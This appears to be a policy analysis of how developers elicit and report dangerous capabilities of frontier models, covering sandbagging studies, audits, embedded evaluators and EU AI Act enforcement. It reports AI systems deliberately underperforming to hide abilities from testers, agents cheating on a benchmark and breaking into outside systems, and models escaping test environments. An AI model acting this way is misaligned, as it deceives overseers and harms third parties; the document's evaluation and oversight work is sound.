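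If the runs are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between 30% and 45% is about 2 to 28 percentage points, so chance could explain some of the gap. The comparison also requires both sides to use the same scoring rule, which Anthropic and METR may not have done for their RE-Bench scores.

*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) proposes that providers publish their results as lower bounds and disclose the elicitation conditions.

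An outside run that finds no gap can still be useful evidence if the outsider is good at finding gaps. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that the developer's score understates the model's capability by at least 10 points. If the outside team would find such a gap 80% of the time, its failure to find one should reduce the reader's estimate to about 17%. If the team would find it only 20% of the time, the estimate should fall only to about 44%. Outsiders therefore need to know how often their methods find such gaps.

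Even a good elicitation method may fail against a model that perfectly imitates a weaker one. As *Position* (2026) notes, stronger elicitation doesn't solve this problem, so a hundred failed runs would be no better evidence that the model lacks a capability than one failed run.

### Six ways to look for a gap

| Method | What the outsider needs | What it can show | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
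| Transcript review | Full logs or a random sample, ideally with the model's reasoning | Refusals, crashes and early stops that someone could fix | Misses an ability the model never displays |
| Independent rerun | The same model version, tasks and scoring rule | A minimum size for the gap | Shows little if the score is no higher |
| Comparison with a fine-tuned version | Permission to train the model, and good example answers | Abilities that prompting missed | Training may teach a new ability |
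| Trial on a model with a known hidden ability | A specially trained model to practise on | How often a method recovers what is hidden | Real hidden abilities may be harder to recover |
| Records of effort and compute | Logs of tokens, time and settings tried | Whether the developer did what it reported | A team can spend heavily and still work badly |
| Comparison with later findings | A precise, dated claim and later research | The developer's track record | Arrives after release |

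Transcript review usually has to be followed by a rerun. In the example, if reviewers find that a tool crashed in 12 of the 70 failures, the score with a working tool could be anywhere from 30% to 42%, and someone has to rerun those 12 tasks to find out.

A rerun is hard to interpret when its set-up differs from the original test's. *Frontier Lag* reports that METR found changes in elicitation affected results much more than changes in model version on certain agentic tasks. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that more sources of variation affect the result as a test expands from a model to a whole system and then to several agents. Outsiders will learn more by changing one thing at a time than by replacing the whole scaffold.

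The most useful record is probably the score at each token budget, which shows whether performance was still rising when the developer stopped. A list of the settings tried can show whether the developer reported its best result. But records can make poor elicitation look thorough, since a team could log forty versions of a bad prompt.

Outsiders who compare a developer's claim with later findings need to account for improvements in elicitation. Suppose a developer claims in March that no realistic attacker could get its model to score above 40% on a test, and outsiders reach 55% in September. The outsiders could test the same model again using only techniques that were public in March. If they still reach 55%, the developer could have found the ability at the time. If they reach only 40%, the other 15 points came from later techniques, which the developer's safety margin should have covered.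 Developers need to keep old models available to researchers for these retests to be possible.

### Practising on models with a hidden ability

METR suggests testing elicitation on password-locked models, which Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues built in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024). They trained a fairly strong model to imitate a much weaker one unless the prompt contained the password, then measured how much of the hidden performance each elicitation method recovered without the password.

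They also had to decide what separates revealing an ability from supplying it. In their account, a model has a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out. Asking the model to act as a professional translator would be reasonable, but pasting in a French–English dictionary would not.

Fine-tuning on good demonstrations worked very well. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Training on one kind of problem often recovered hidden performance on other kinds too.

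The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When they came from a weaker model, performance often stayed far below the hidden level, however many the researchers used. Greenblatt and colleagues noted that this weakens the conclusions from Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, in which testers fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. The same problem arises for any ability that exceeds what human experts can demonstrate.

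Testers who have no demonstrations can use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers. This recovered most of the hidden coding ability but worked less well on mathematics, where the locked model's answers were so poor that there was little to reward. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) found that reinforcement learning failed to recover the ability of some locked models, but fine-tuning on good examples recovered it.

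Researchers have since looked for methods that need few or no demonstrations. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) tried adding random noise to models trained or instructed to underperform. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) intervened in a model's internal activity instead of retraining it, and reported results as good as fine-tuning's across eleven locked models. On three locked models released by other researchers, it recovered 99%, 94% and 44% of the gap between locked and unlocked performance.

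The ranking of elicitation methods can change from one model to the next. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) compared several methods on versions of Mistral, a small open model. The table gives each method's accuracy on a password-locked version and on a "circuit-broken" one, in which a safety technique had disrupted the model's internal processing.

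| Method | Password-locked | Circuit-broken |
|---|---|---|
| Five solved examples in the prompt | 57.8% | 26.8% |
| Supplying the start of the answer | 57.0% | 60.8% |
| Light fine-tuning | 39.2% | 55.2% |
| Random noise | 15.6% | 0.0% |
| The paper's new method | 52.3% | 57.1% |

A team that has time for only one elicitation method is taking a large risk. An evaluator who only fine-tuned the locked model would have measured a score about 19 points lower than one who put five examples in the prompt. On the other model, the five examples did much worse than fine-tuning. Fine-tuning results on the locked model also varied widely over five trials, so a single attempt could have been seriously misleading.

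### A blind test of the testers

The researchers in these experiments knew that each model was hiding something, which a real evaluator wouldn't know. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), from AISI, Anthropic and the research non-profit FAR.AI, therefore ran a blind test in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on purpose, and gave the three honest ones distracting habits or other misleading features. A second team had to identify the underperformers.

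The testers first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine the models' internal activity. They classified one of the five models correctly. They were over 90% confident that each of the three honest models was underperforming, although the rules gave them a reason to exaggerate. They said Cedar was the only model anyone should deploy, but it was hiding its abilities on almost every task.

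Transcript review failed on Cedar because Cedar's answers looked like those of the weak model it had learned to imitate. The method also produced false alarms. To make one of the honest models, the other team had copied a small model and padded the copy to look larger. The testers expected more from a model of that size and took its ordinary mistakes as evidence of sandbagging. Prompting was no better, since it improved some honest models more than it improved Cedar.

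In a second phase, the testers had 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct demonstration from the relevant task exposed Cedar as an underperformer. Oak, the other underperformer, hid only its hacking ability, and the testers ran out of time before training it on that task. They classified two of the five models correctly. Later analysis showed that the same training would have exposed Oak too.

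Training can also make a gap look larger than it is. Oak's password raised its hacking score by 13 points, but training on one demonstration raised it by 35. An honest model gained 10 points on science questions from similar training, and several models learned to play noughts and crosses almost perfectly because their opponent always made the same moves. The extra points belong in g if the attacker can fine-tune the model, but not if the attacker can only send it prompts.

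Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train models on the tasks in the test to remove possible sandbagging, even when they can't tell whether there is any. This is sensible, because in a safety test it matters more to measure the model's full performance than to diagnose sandbagging. But in the final game the method was tried on only two underperforming models, both built from the same original model. It succeeded on both, which is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as low as 22%. The researchers also caution that models with artificial locks may be easier to elicit than a model that underperforms for its own reasons.

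### Making developers defend the assumption

If outsiders can't prove that g is small, a regulator could require the developer to explain why it believes so. Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue for this in *Declare and Justify*. They start from the reasoning behind most safety tests, which is that a model is probably safe if evaluators couldn't get it to do a task. That follows only if the evaluators have considered every relevant threat, if a model that can't do the test task also can't do the dangerous one, and if the evaluators have elicited the model adequately.

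For misuse, they think a developer may be able to justify the assumption about elicitation. Its evaluators can fine-tune a version without safety training, while the public has only monitored access. If the evaluators, with those advantages, can't get dangerous help from the model, the public probably can't either.

For harm that a model might cause by itself, evaluators have no human attacker to match, so they would have to get close to the model's true limit. They could fall short because they don't know of a technique or because the model deliberately underperforms. Barnett and Thiergart say it is currently unclear how anyone could justify assuming that evaluators have come close to that limit.

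One proposal is for developers to publish their assumptions and justifications where this is safe, and for independent experts to review them. Under it, regulators could halt development if tests revealed unacceptable danger or if the justifications were inadequate.

The obvious objection is that this rule might halt frontier development immediately, since nobody can yet justify the assumption about autonomous models. Barnett and Thiergart seem willing to accept this for high-risk systems, where they want assumptions to hold with very high probability. A critic could reply that the rule is a moratorium presented as a disclosure requirement. It might also penalize a developer for admitting uncertainty while letting one with a confident but poor argument continue.

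A milder rule could let the developer continue if it applied safeguards as a precaution, although this works less well for autonomy risks than for misuse risks.

The argument about misuse also fails once a developer publishes a model's weights, because attackers then have at least as much access as the evaluators. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* therefore calls for elicitation testing before release whenever the provider will have no control over the model afterwards.

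Developers might also write boilerplate that satisfies lawyers but gives reviewers no useful information. Of the 20 evaluation reports that Staufer and colleagues examined, 18 discussed limitations but only 12 discussed assumptions, usually in general terms. Reviewers could reduce this problem by insisting on claims that outsiders could refute by running the test themselves. For example, developers could replace "We used appropriate elicitation" with "no attacker with $10,000 could exceed 40% on this test," which a single valid score of 55% within that budget would disprove.

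### What an audit would cover

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. Some of its contributors work for organisations that could carry out such audits, including METR and Apollo Research.

At the lowest level, auditors spend a few weeks to a few months testing one system. They use an API to access several versions of the model, can switch off its safety filters, and mostly accept what the company tells them. The paper very roughly estimates the cost at $300,000 to $600,000. Such an audit can detect dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out, but the paper says it can't detect "capabilities requiring sophisticated elicitation".

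The second level takes months and might cost $1 million or more. Auditors see testing logs and compute records, remove every safeguard, interview staff and rerun a sample of the company's own tests. They also investigate sandbagging, partly by looking at the model's internals. They should be able to catch a company that has chosen only its most favourable results.

The top two levels involve continuous access and could cost several million dollars a year. Both are meant to catch concealment, and the highest is also meant to catch deliberate deception, but neither is feasible yet. Brundage and colleagues recommend the lowest level as a baseline for frontier AI and the second-lowest as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

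The recommended baseline would therefore miss most of what critics of weak elicitation worry about. Even at the second level, reproducing a company's 30% score confirms R but provides no information about S. To learn about the gap, auditors need time and money to try to beat the company's score. The budget for a full evaluation in METR's example protocol was a few million dollars, so auditors with $500,000 could probably attempt this for only one or two risks.

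### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Embedded evaluators work inside a developer with roughly the access of an employee. They could check directly whether engineers have a better scaffold than the one used in the safety tests. METR previously had to ask OpenAI for written confirmation on this point.

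Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. Accenture would not meet the standard that a group of evaluators proposed in an open letter, which argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

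The arrangement with METR is stronger. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams have. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question publicly.

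Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, where weak elicitation would matter a great deal. SecureBio has the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers of access and needs the company's approval to publish. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI, concerned about trade secrets, sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish.

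OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. It gives each evaluator some of the resources its own researchers use, depending on what the assessment needs. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms provide less than the employee-level access Altman had promised.

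Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, but may not request redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. The restriction on publishing what employees say could matter for elicitation, since an engineer's remark that a test used an outdated scaffold may be the best evidence available.

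The initial assessments in OpenAI's pilot concern alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. Apollo, for example, will examine whether models might covertly work against their developers. These assessments also do not directly check whether OpenAI's biology or hacking tests reached the highest score an attacker could get.

Staff may also hesitate to speak to evaluators. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported in October that OpenAI had dismissed three employees, two of whom believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said the employees had broken its rules on sensitive information. Whichever account is correct, employees who fear for their jobs will be less frank with embedded evaluators, who depend on frank conversations.

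Both companies still choose their evaluators and can decline to renew an agreement. Readers of a published review should at least be able to see how the company chose and paid the reviewer. In the evaluation reports that Staufer and colleagues graded, this information received the lowest average score of any category, 0.15 out of 2.

### Strong tests and containment

In a hacking test, strong elicitation means removing a capable model's safeguards and encouraging it to break into computer systems. Several tests in 2026 went wrong when models reached real systems.

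In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, August 2026). Later in July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026).

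Both companies then restricted their own testing. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026) that, after another incident that month, OpenAI said it would pause other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

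These pauses were reasonable, since no capability estimate justifies breaking into another company's systems. But outsiders can't verify anything while testing is paused, and tighter controls can lower the model's score when testing resumes. If a model solves 60% of tasks with web access and 48% without it, removing access adds 12 points to the gap between its measured and actual capability. Under the EU Code, testers should give the model the same tools users will have, so a provider that removes web access from a test should explain how it made up for the loss.

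Testers can build an offline copy of the websites and services that the model needs, but this is expensive, and the copy may lack something useful. Alternatively, they can measure how much web access helps an older, weaker model that is easier to contain, then add that gain to the new model's score. The gain added might be too small, because newer models often make better use of extra resources.

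Containment also affects where outsiders should work. Sending a version of a model without safeguards to five organisations creates five places where a test could go wrong. An embedded evaluator can run the same test on the developer's own systems, under one set of controls and with staff watching. But the evaluator depends on the developer for computing power and permission to try risky set-ups, so the published result should list any tools or methods the developer refused.

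## How the EU can enforce the duty

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over providers of general-purpose AI models on 2 August 2026. Until then, it depended on their voluntary cooperation. In May, The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reported that OpenAI had offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, while four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model had not led to access. The Commission can now demand access and fine a provider that refuses.

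The AI Office still prefers to start informally. The European Commission calls its technical compliance dialogues with providers "a first tool of choice" and says it may use formal powers where these dialogues aren't enough. The table lists the formal steps, though the AI Office can skip some of them. For example, it can request information without an alert from the scientific panel.

| Step | What the Commission needs | What the provider can expect |
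|---|---|---|
| Alert (Article 90) | A panel majority with reason to suspect a concrete risk | No right of reply at this stage |
| Information request (Article 91) | A purpose connected with compliance | The legal basis, the questions, a deadline and a warning about fines |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Too little information to judge compliance, or a systemic risk to investigate | A decision specifying the access, and a chance to object to the expert |
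| Measures (Article 93) | For added safeguards, a serious and substantiated concern from an evaluation | Reasons, and normally a chance to comment first |
| Fine (Article 101) | An intentional or negligent infringement, or a failure to cooperate | Preliminary findings, access to the file and at least 21 days to reply |

### How a case could start

The scientific panel has 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office, according to the European Commission. Under Article 90 of the AI Act, it can send a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. Weak elicitation is not by itself a ground for an alert, so the panel would have to explain what danger the weak tests may have missed. Article 18 of Implementing Regulation 2025/454 requires a simple majority of the members to approve an alert, or 31 votes if all 60 seats are filled.

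Companies that build products on a model can complain to the European Commission about breaches of Articles 53 to 55, and the Commission confirms that this includes breaches of the duty to evaluate. A university group that only tests models would not qualify, but it could send its results to the panel, which may include in an alert any information it considers relevant. An engineer who knows that a test was poor could report it through the AI Office's whistleblower tool.

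The Commission can request information under Article 91 without evidence of a breach. It can ask for the provider's documentation and anything else it needs to assess compliance. A good request about elicitation would cover the score at each token budget, the reason for stopping, the settings that testers tried and discarded, and any stronger scaffold used elsewhere in the company. Signatories of the Code should have most of this on record.

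### The Commission's own test

If the provider's answers don't show whether it complied, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92, after consulting the AI Board. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert. Before requesting access, it may hold a structured dialogue with the provider about internal testing.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed rules. It entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). The rules are favourable to strong elicitation. The Commission can ask for the model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, and for every level of access that the provider's employees have. With the weights, testers could fine-tune the model. The regulation doesn't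 mention helpful-only versions, but it forbids technical constraints that "materially impede an appropriate evaluation", and constant refusals would arguably do that.

The Commission can also set minimum speeds, which matter because a single run of 50 million tokens would take more than 11 days at 50 tokens per second. It can require the provider to switch off logging, which keeps the test questions secret.

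The Commission may appoint outside experts to run the test. When judging their independence, it must consider shared staff and resources, and any contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. This could complicate appointments, because the organisations with the most practice in eliciting frontier models' capabilities, such as METR and Apollo Research, have agreements with the companies that build them. The regulation doesn't automatically exclude them. The Commission can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly, or choose from a standing list if it sets one up.

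A provider can object to an expert it considers unqualified or too close to a competitor. The objection alone can end the appointment only if it "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert doesn't meet the criteria, so a provider would struggle to delay a test by objecting.

### An odd gap in the power to order measures

Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and authorised representatives. It can ask for safeguards if its own evaluation raised a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk. It can also ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

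The duty to evaluate models is in Article 55 of the AI Act, but the Commission's Article 93 power to request compliance measures covers only Articles 53 and 54. So although the Commission can take a model off the market, it has no express power to tell the provider to repeat a weak test. It could probably get the same result indirectly, by restricting the model until the provider tests it properly or by raising the problem in a structured dialogue. If the provider offers "mitigation measures" in that dialogue, the Commission can make them binding. But better testing is not obviously a mitigation measure, so a promise to retest might not become binding.

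Article 94 also gives the provider some protection through the procedural rights in the EU's market surveillance regulation. These include written reasons and, except in urgent cases, at least ten working days to comment before the authority acts.

In an emergency, the Commission can order interim measures, including a ban on releasing the model, before it opens proceedings. There must be a risk of serious damage, for instance to health, and a prima facie finding that the provider broke the Act. A low score from a careless test would hardly be enough without evidence of what the model can actually do.

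### Fines and the right to reply

Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The €15 million figure applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million.

The Commission can fine a provider for breaking the relevant rules, failing to answer an information request properly, ignoring a measure under Article 93, or refusing access to a model. In each case, the provider must have acted intentionally or negligently, according to the wording on ai-act-law.eu. Proving that elicitation fell below the state of the art requires expert evidence about what was possible at the time, whereas the provider's logs may be enough to prove that an answer was misleading. For example, if a provider told the AI Office that scores had levelled off at 5 million tokens and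 the logs show them still rising, the Commission could fine it for the answer without deciding whether 5 million tokens was enough.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings. The provider then has at least 21 days to reply in no more than 50 pages, not counting evidence in annexes. It can see the documents cited in the findings, with confidential passages removed. Outside lawyers and technical experts it names can normally see the whole unredacted file, except internal papers of the Commission and other authorities, but they may not show the provider what they read. In a dispute about elicitation, the provider's experts could therefore check the Commission's test runs without the provider seeing the Commission's tests or a competitor's scaffold.

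The Commission has five years to impose a fine, starting when the conduct ends. Each information request or other formal step restarts this period, up to a limit of ten years. A provider would still be liable even if it had replaced the model by then. The Commission can also reopen a closed case if the provider's information was incomplete or if the model's systemic risks change significantly. Such a change could occur if someone later found a much better way to elicit the model's capabilities.

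### What the AI Office has asked so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026), the lawyer Mätzler dates them to 24 August. A law firm's article on Mondaq gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely, since Mätzler's firm represents providers that deal with the AI Office and 29 August was a Saturday, though the requests may not all have gone out on one day.

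The Commission sent two sets of requests. One went to more than 30 companies and concerned copyright and summaries of training data. The other concerned safety, security, independent external evaluations and monitoring after release. Mätzler says providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Article 91 obliges providers to supply what the Commission asks for, although the requests were titled "Simple request for information".

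The Commission did not name the recipients at first. In October it became public that they included OpenAI and Anthropic, as cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reported. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, later said the AI Office had asked the largest companies how they used external experts to test their models. She said the companies had replied and the AI Office was analysing their answers.

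In November the AI Office sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had escaped from test environments. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, Virkkunen said the Commission had received incident reports but lacked an overall picture, and had learned of some cases from the press. Uuk (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the questions covered the number of incidents, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

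None of the published accounts mentions a question about elicitation. The August questions on external evaluation come closest, because the Code holds external evaluators to the same elicitation standard as the provider's own team. An answer that listed the evaluators' access, time and token budgets, rather than only their names, would reveal a good deal about their elicitation. The question about monitoring is relevant to sandbagging, since a model could underperform unnoticed if nobody can follow its reasoning.

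The November questions also raised the problem of when the AI Act starts to apply. Some lawyers argue that it doesn't cover models still in testing. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission would not apply the rules during the test phase unless a model got out and affected the EU market. If the AI Office keeps to this, it will normally challenge a provider's elicitation only after the model is on sale.

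### Who would do the testing

Information requests cost much less than testing a frontier model. METR budgeted a few million dollars for a full evaluation in its example protocol. To run such tests, the AI Office would also need people who can build a good scaffold. The Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. The European Commission has also invited bids for technical assistance on AI safety, and one part of the contract covers evaluating AI agents.

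In an open letter, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, three organisations that work on AI policy, argue that the EU lacks this kind of capacity. Uuk reports that they object that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and evaluation results. The criticism applies well to elicitation, because an official who can't rerun a test has to trust the company's description of it.

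The AI Office has also started to define who counts as a good external evaluator. On 15 July 2026 it presented experts from 19 organisations with a proposed system for scoring evaluators' qualifications and independence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published on 21 October, says the proposal received positive feedback, questions and concerns. Participants suggested improvements to the criteria for financial and management independence. The qualifications score would be more useful if it included a practical test, for example on a model with a known hidden ability, because a long list of publications doesn't show that a team can find abilities that others missed.

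On 27 November the AI Office invited proposals for a second workshop, planned for January 2027, on embedded evaluators. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks what access they should have, including to models a company uses only internally, and on what grounds a provider may redact or delay their findings. It also asks whether a regulator such as the AI Office should grade them. Anthropic's and OpenAI's arrangements differ most on these points. If participants agree on what good embedded evaluation involves, the AI Office could later cite that agreement as evidence of the state of the art.

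### If an outside group doubles the score

Suppose a provider that has signed the Code releases a model on 1 October. It has reported to the AI Office that the model solved 24 of 100 hacking tasks. The provider's dangerous tier begins at 50%, but it sets its limit at 40% to leave a safety margin. On 1 November a university group publishes a score of 48% for the same model.

The AI Office should first check that the two scores are comparable, meaning that the model version, tasks and scoring rule are the same and the model didn't cheat. If they are, chance is very unlikely to explain the difference, because its 95% confidence interval is about 11 to 37 percentage points.

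To find out where the extra 24 points came from, the AI Office could request the provider's logs and, if they weren't enough, appoint an expert to repeat the provider's test, changing one thing at a time. The table shows an invented result.

| Set-up | Score | What the gain suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's original test | 24% | |
| With a crashing tool repaired | 30% | A fault that the provider should have found |
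| With the limit raised from 5 million to 50 million tokens | 42% | Weak testing, unless the provider had a good reason for the limit |
| With a scaffold first published on 20 October | 48% | An advance in technique |

In this version, the provider probably breached the Code when it released the model. Using only what was available on 1 October, the expert reached 42%, above the provider's own limit of 40%, so better elicitation would have changed the assessment. The last six percentage points came from a later technique, and the safety margin is meant to cover such gains.

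The provider could reply that the attackers in its scenarios couldn't afford the larger budget, but this argument would be hard to maintain if 50 million tokens cost at most $60, as in AISI's tests. It could also dispute the order in which the expert made the changes. The gain from the new scaffold might be much larger if the expert added it before raising the token limit, because a better scaffold can waste fewer tokens. The expert should therefore test more than one order before deciding how many points to assign to each of the provider's mistakes.

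If the whole gain came from the new scaffold, the doubled score would not be evidence that elicitation had failed on 1 October. The AI Office could still ask why the provider thought a margin of ten points was enough when one new technique added 24. Whether the margin was reasonable would depend on how much previous techniques had raised the scores of similar models.

The provider has a separate duty to respond to the new result, whatever caused it. It accepted the model's risk because 24% was well below its limit of 40%, and that reasoning no longer holds at 48%. It would have to repeat the assessment, update its Model Report and consider stronger safeguards. It couldn't dismiss the result just because 48% is below the dangerous tier, which starts at 50%, because the group's score is also only a lower bound. If the tier had started at 90% and the limit had been 80%, the provider could more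 plausibly explain why its original conclusion still stood.

A provider that ignored the group's result for several months could therefore break the rules even if its October test had been excellent. The Commission might find this failure easier to prove than weak elicitation, because it wouldn't have to establish which techniques were state of the art on 1 October. It would still have to show that the provider knew about the score and that the score undermined the provider's original reasoning.
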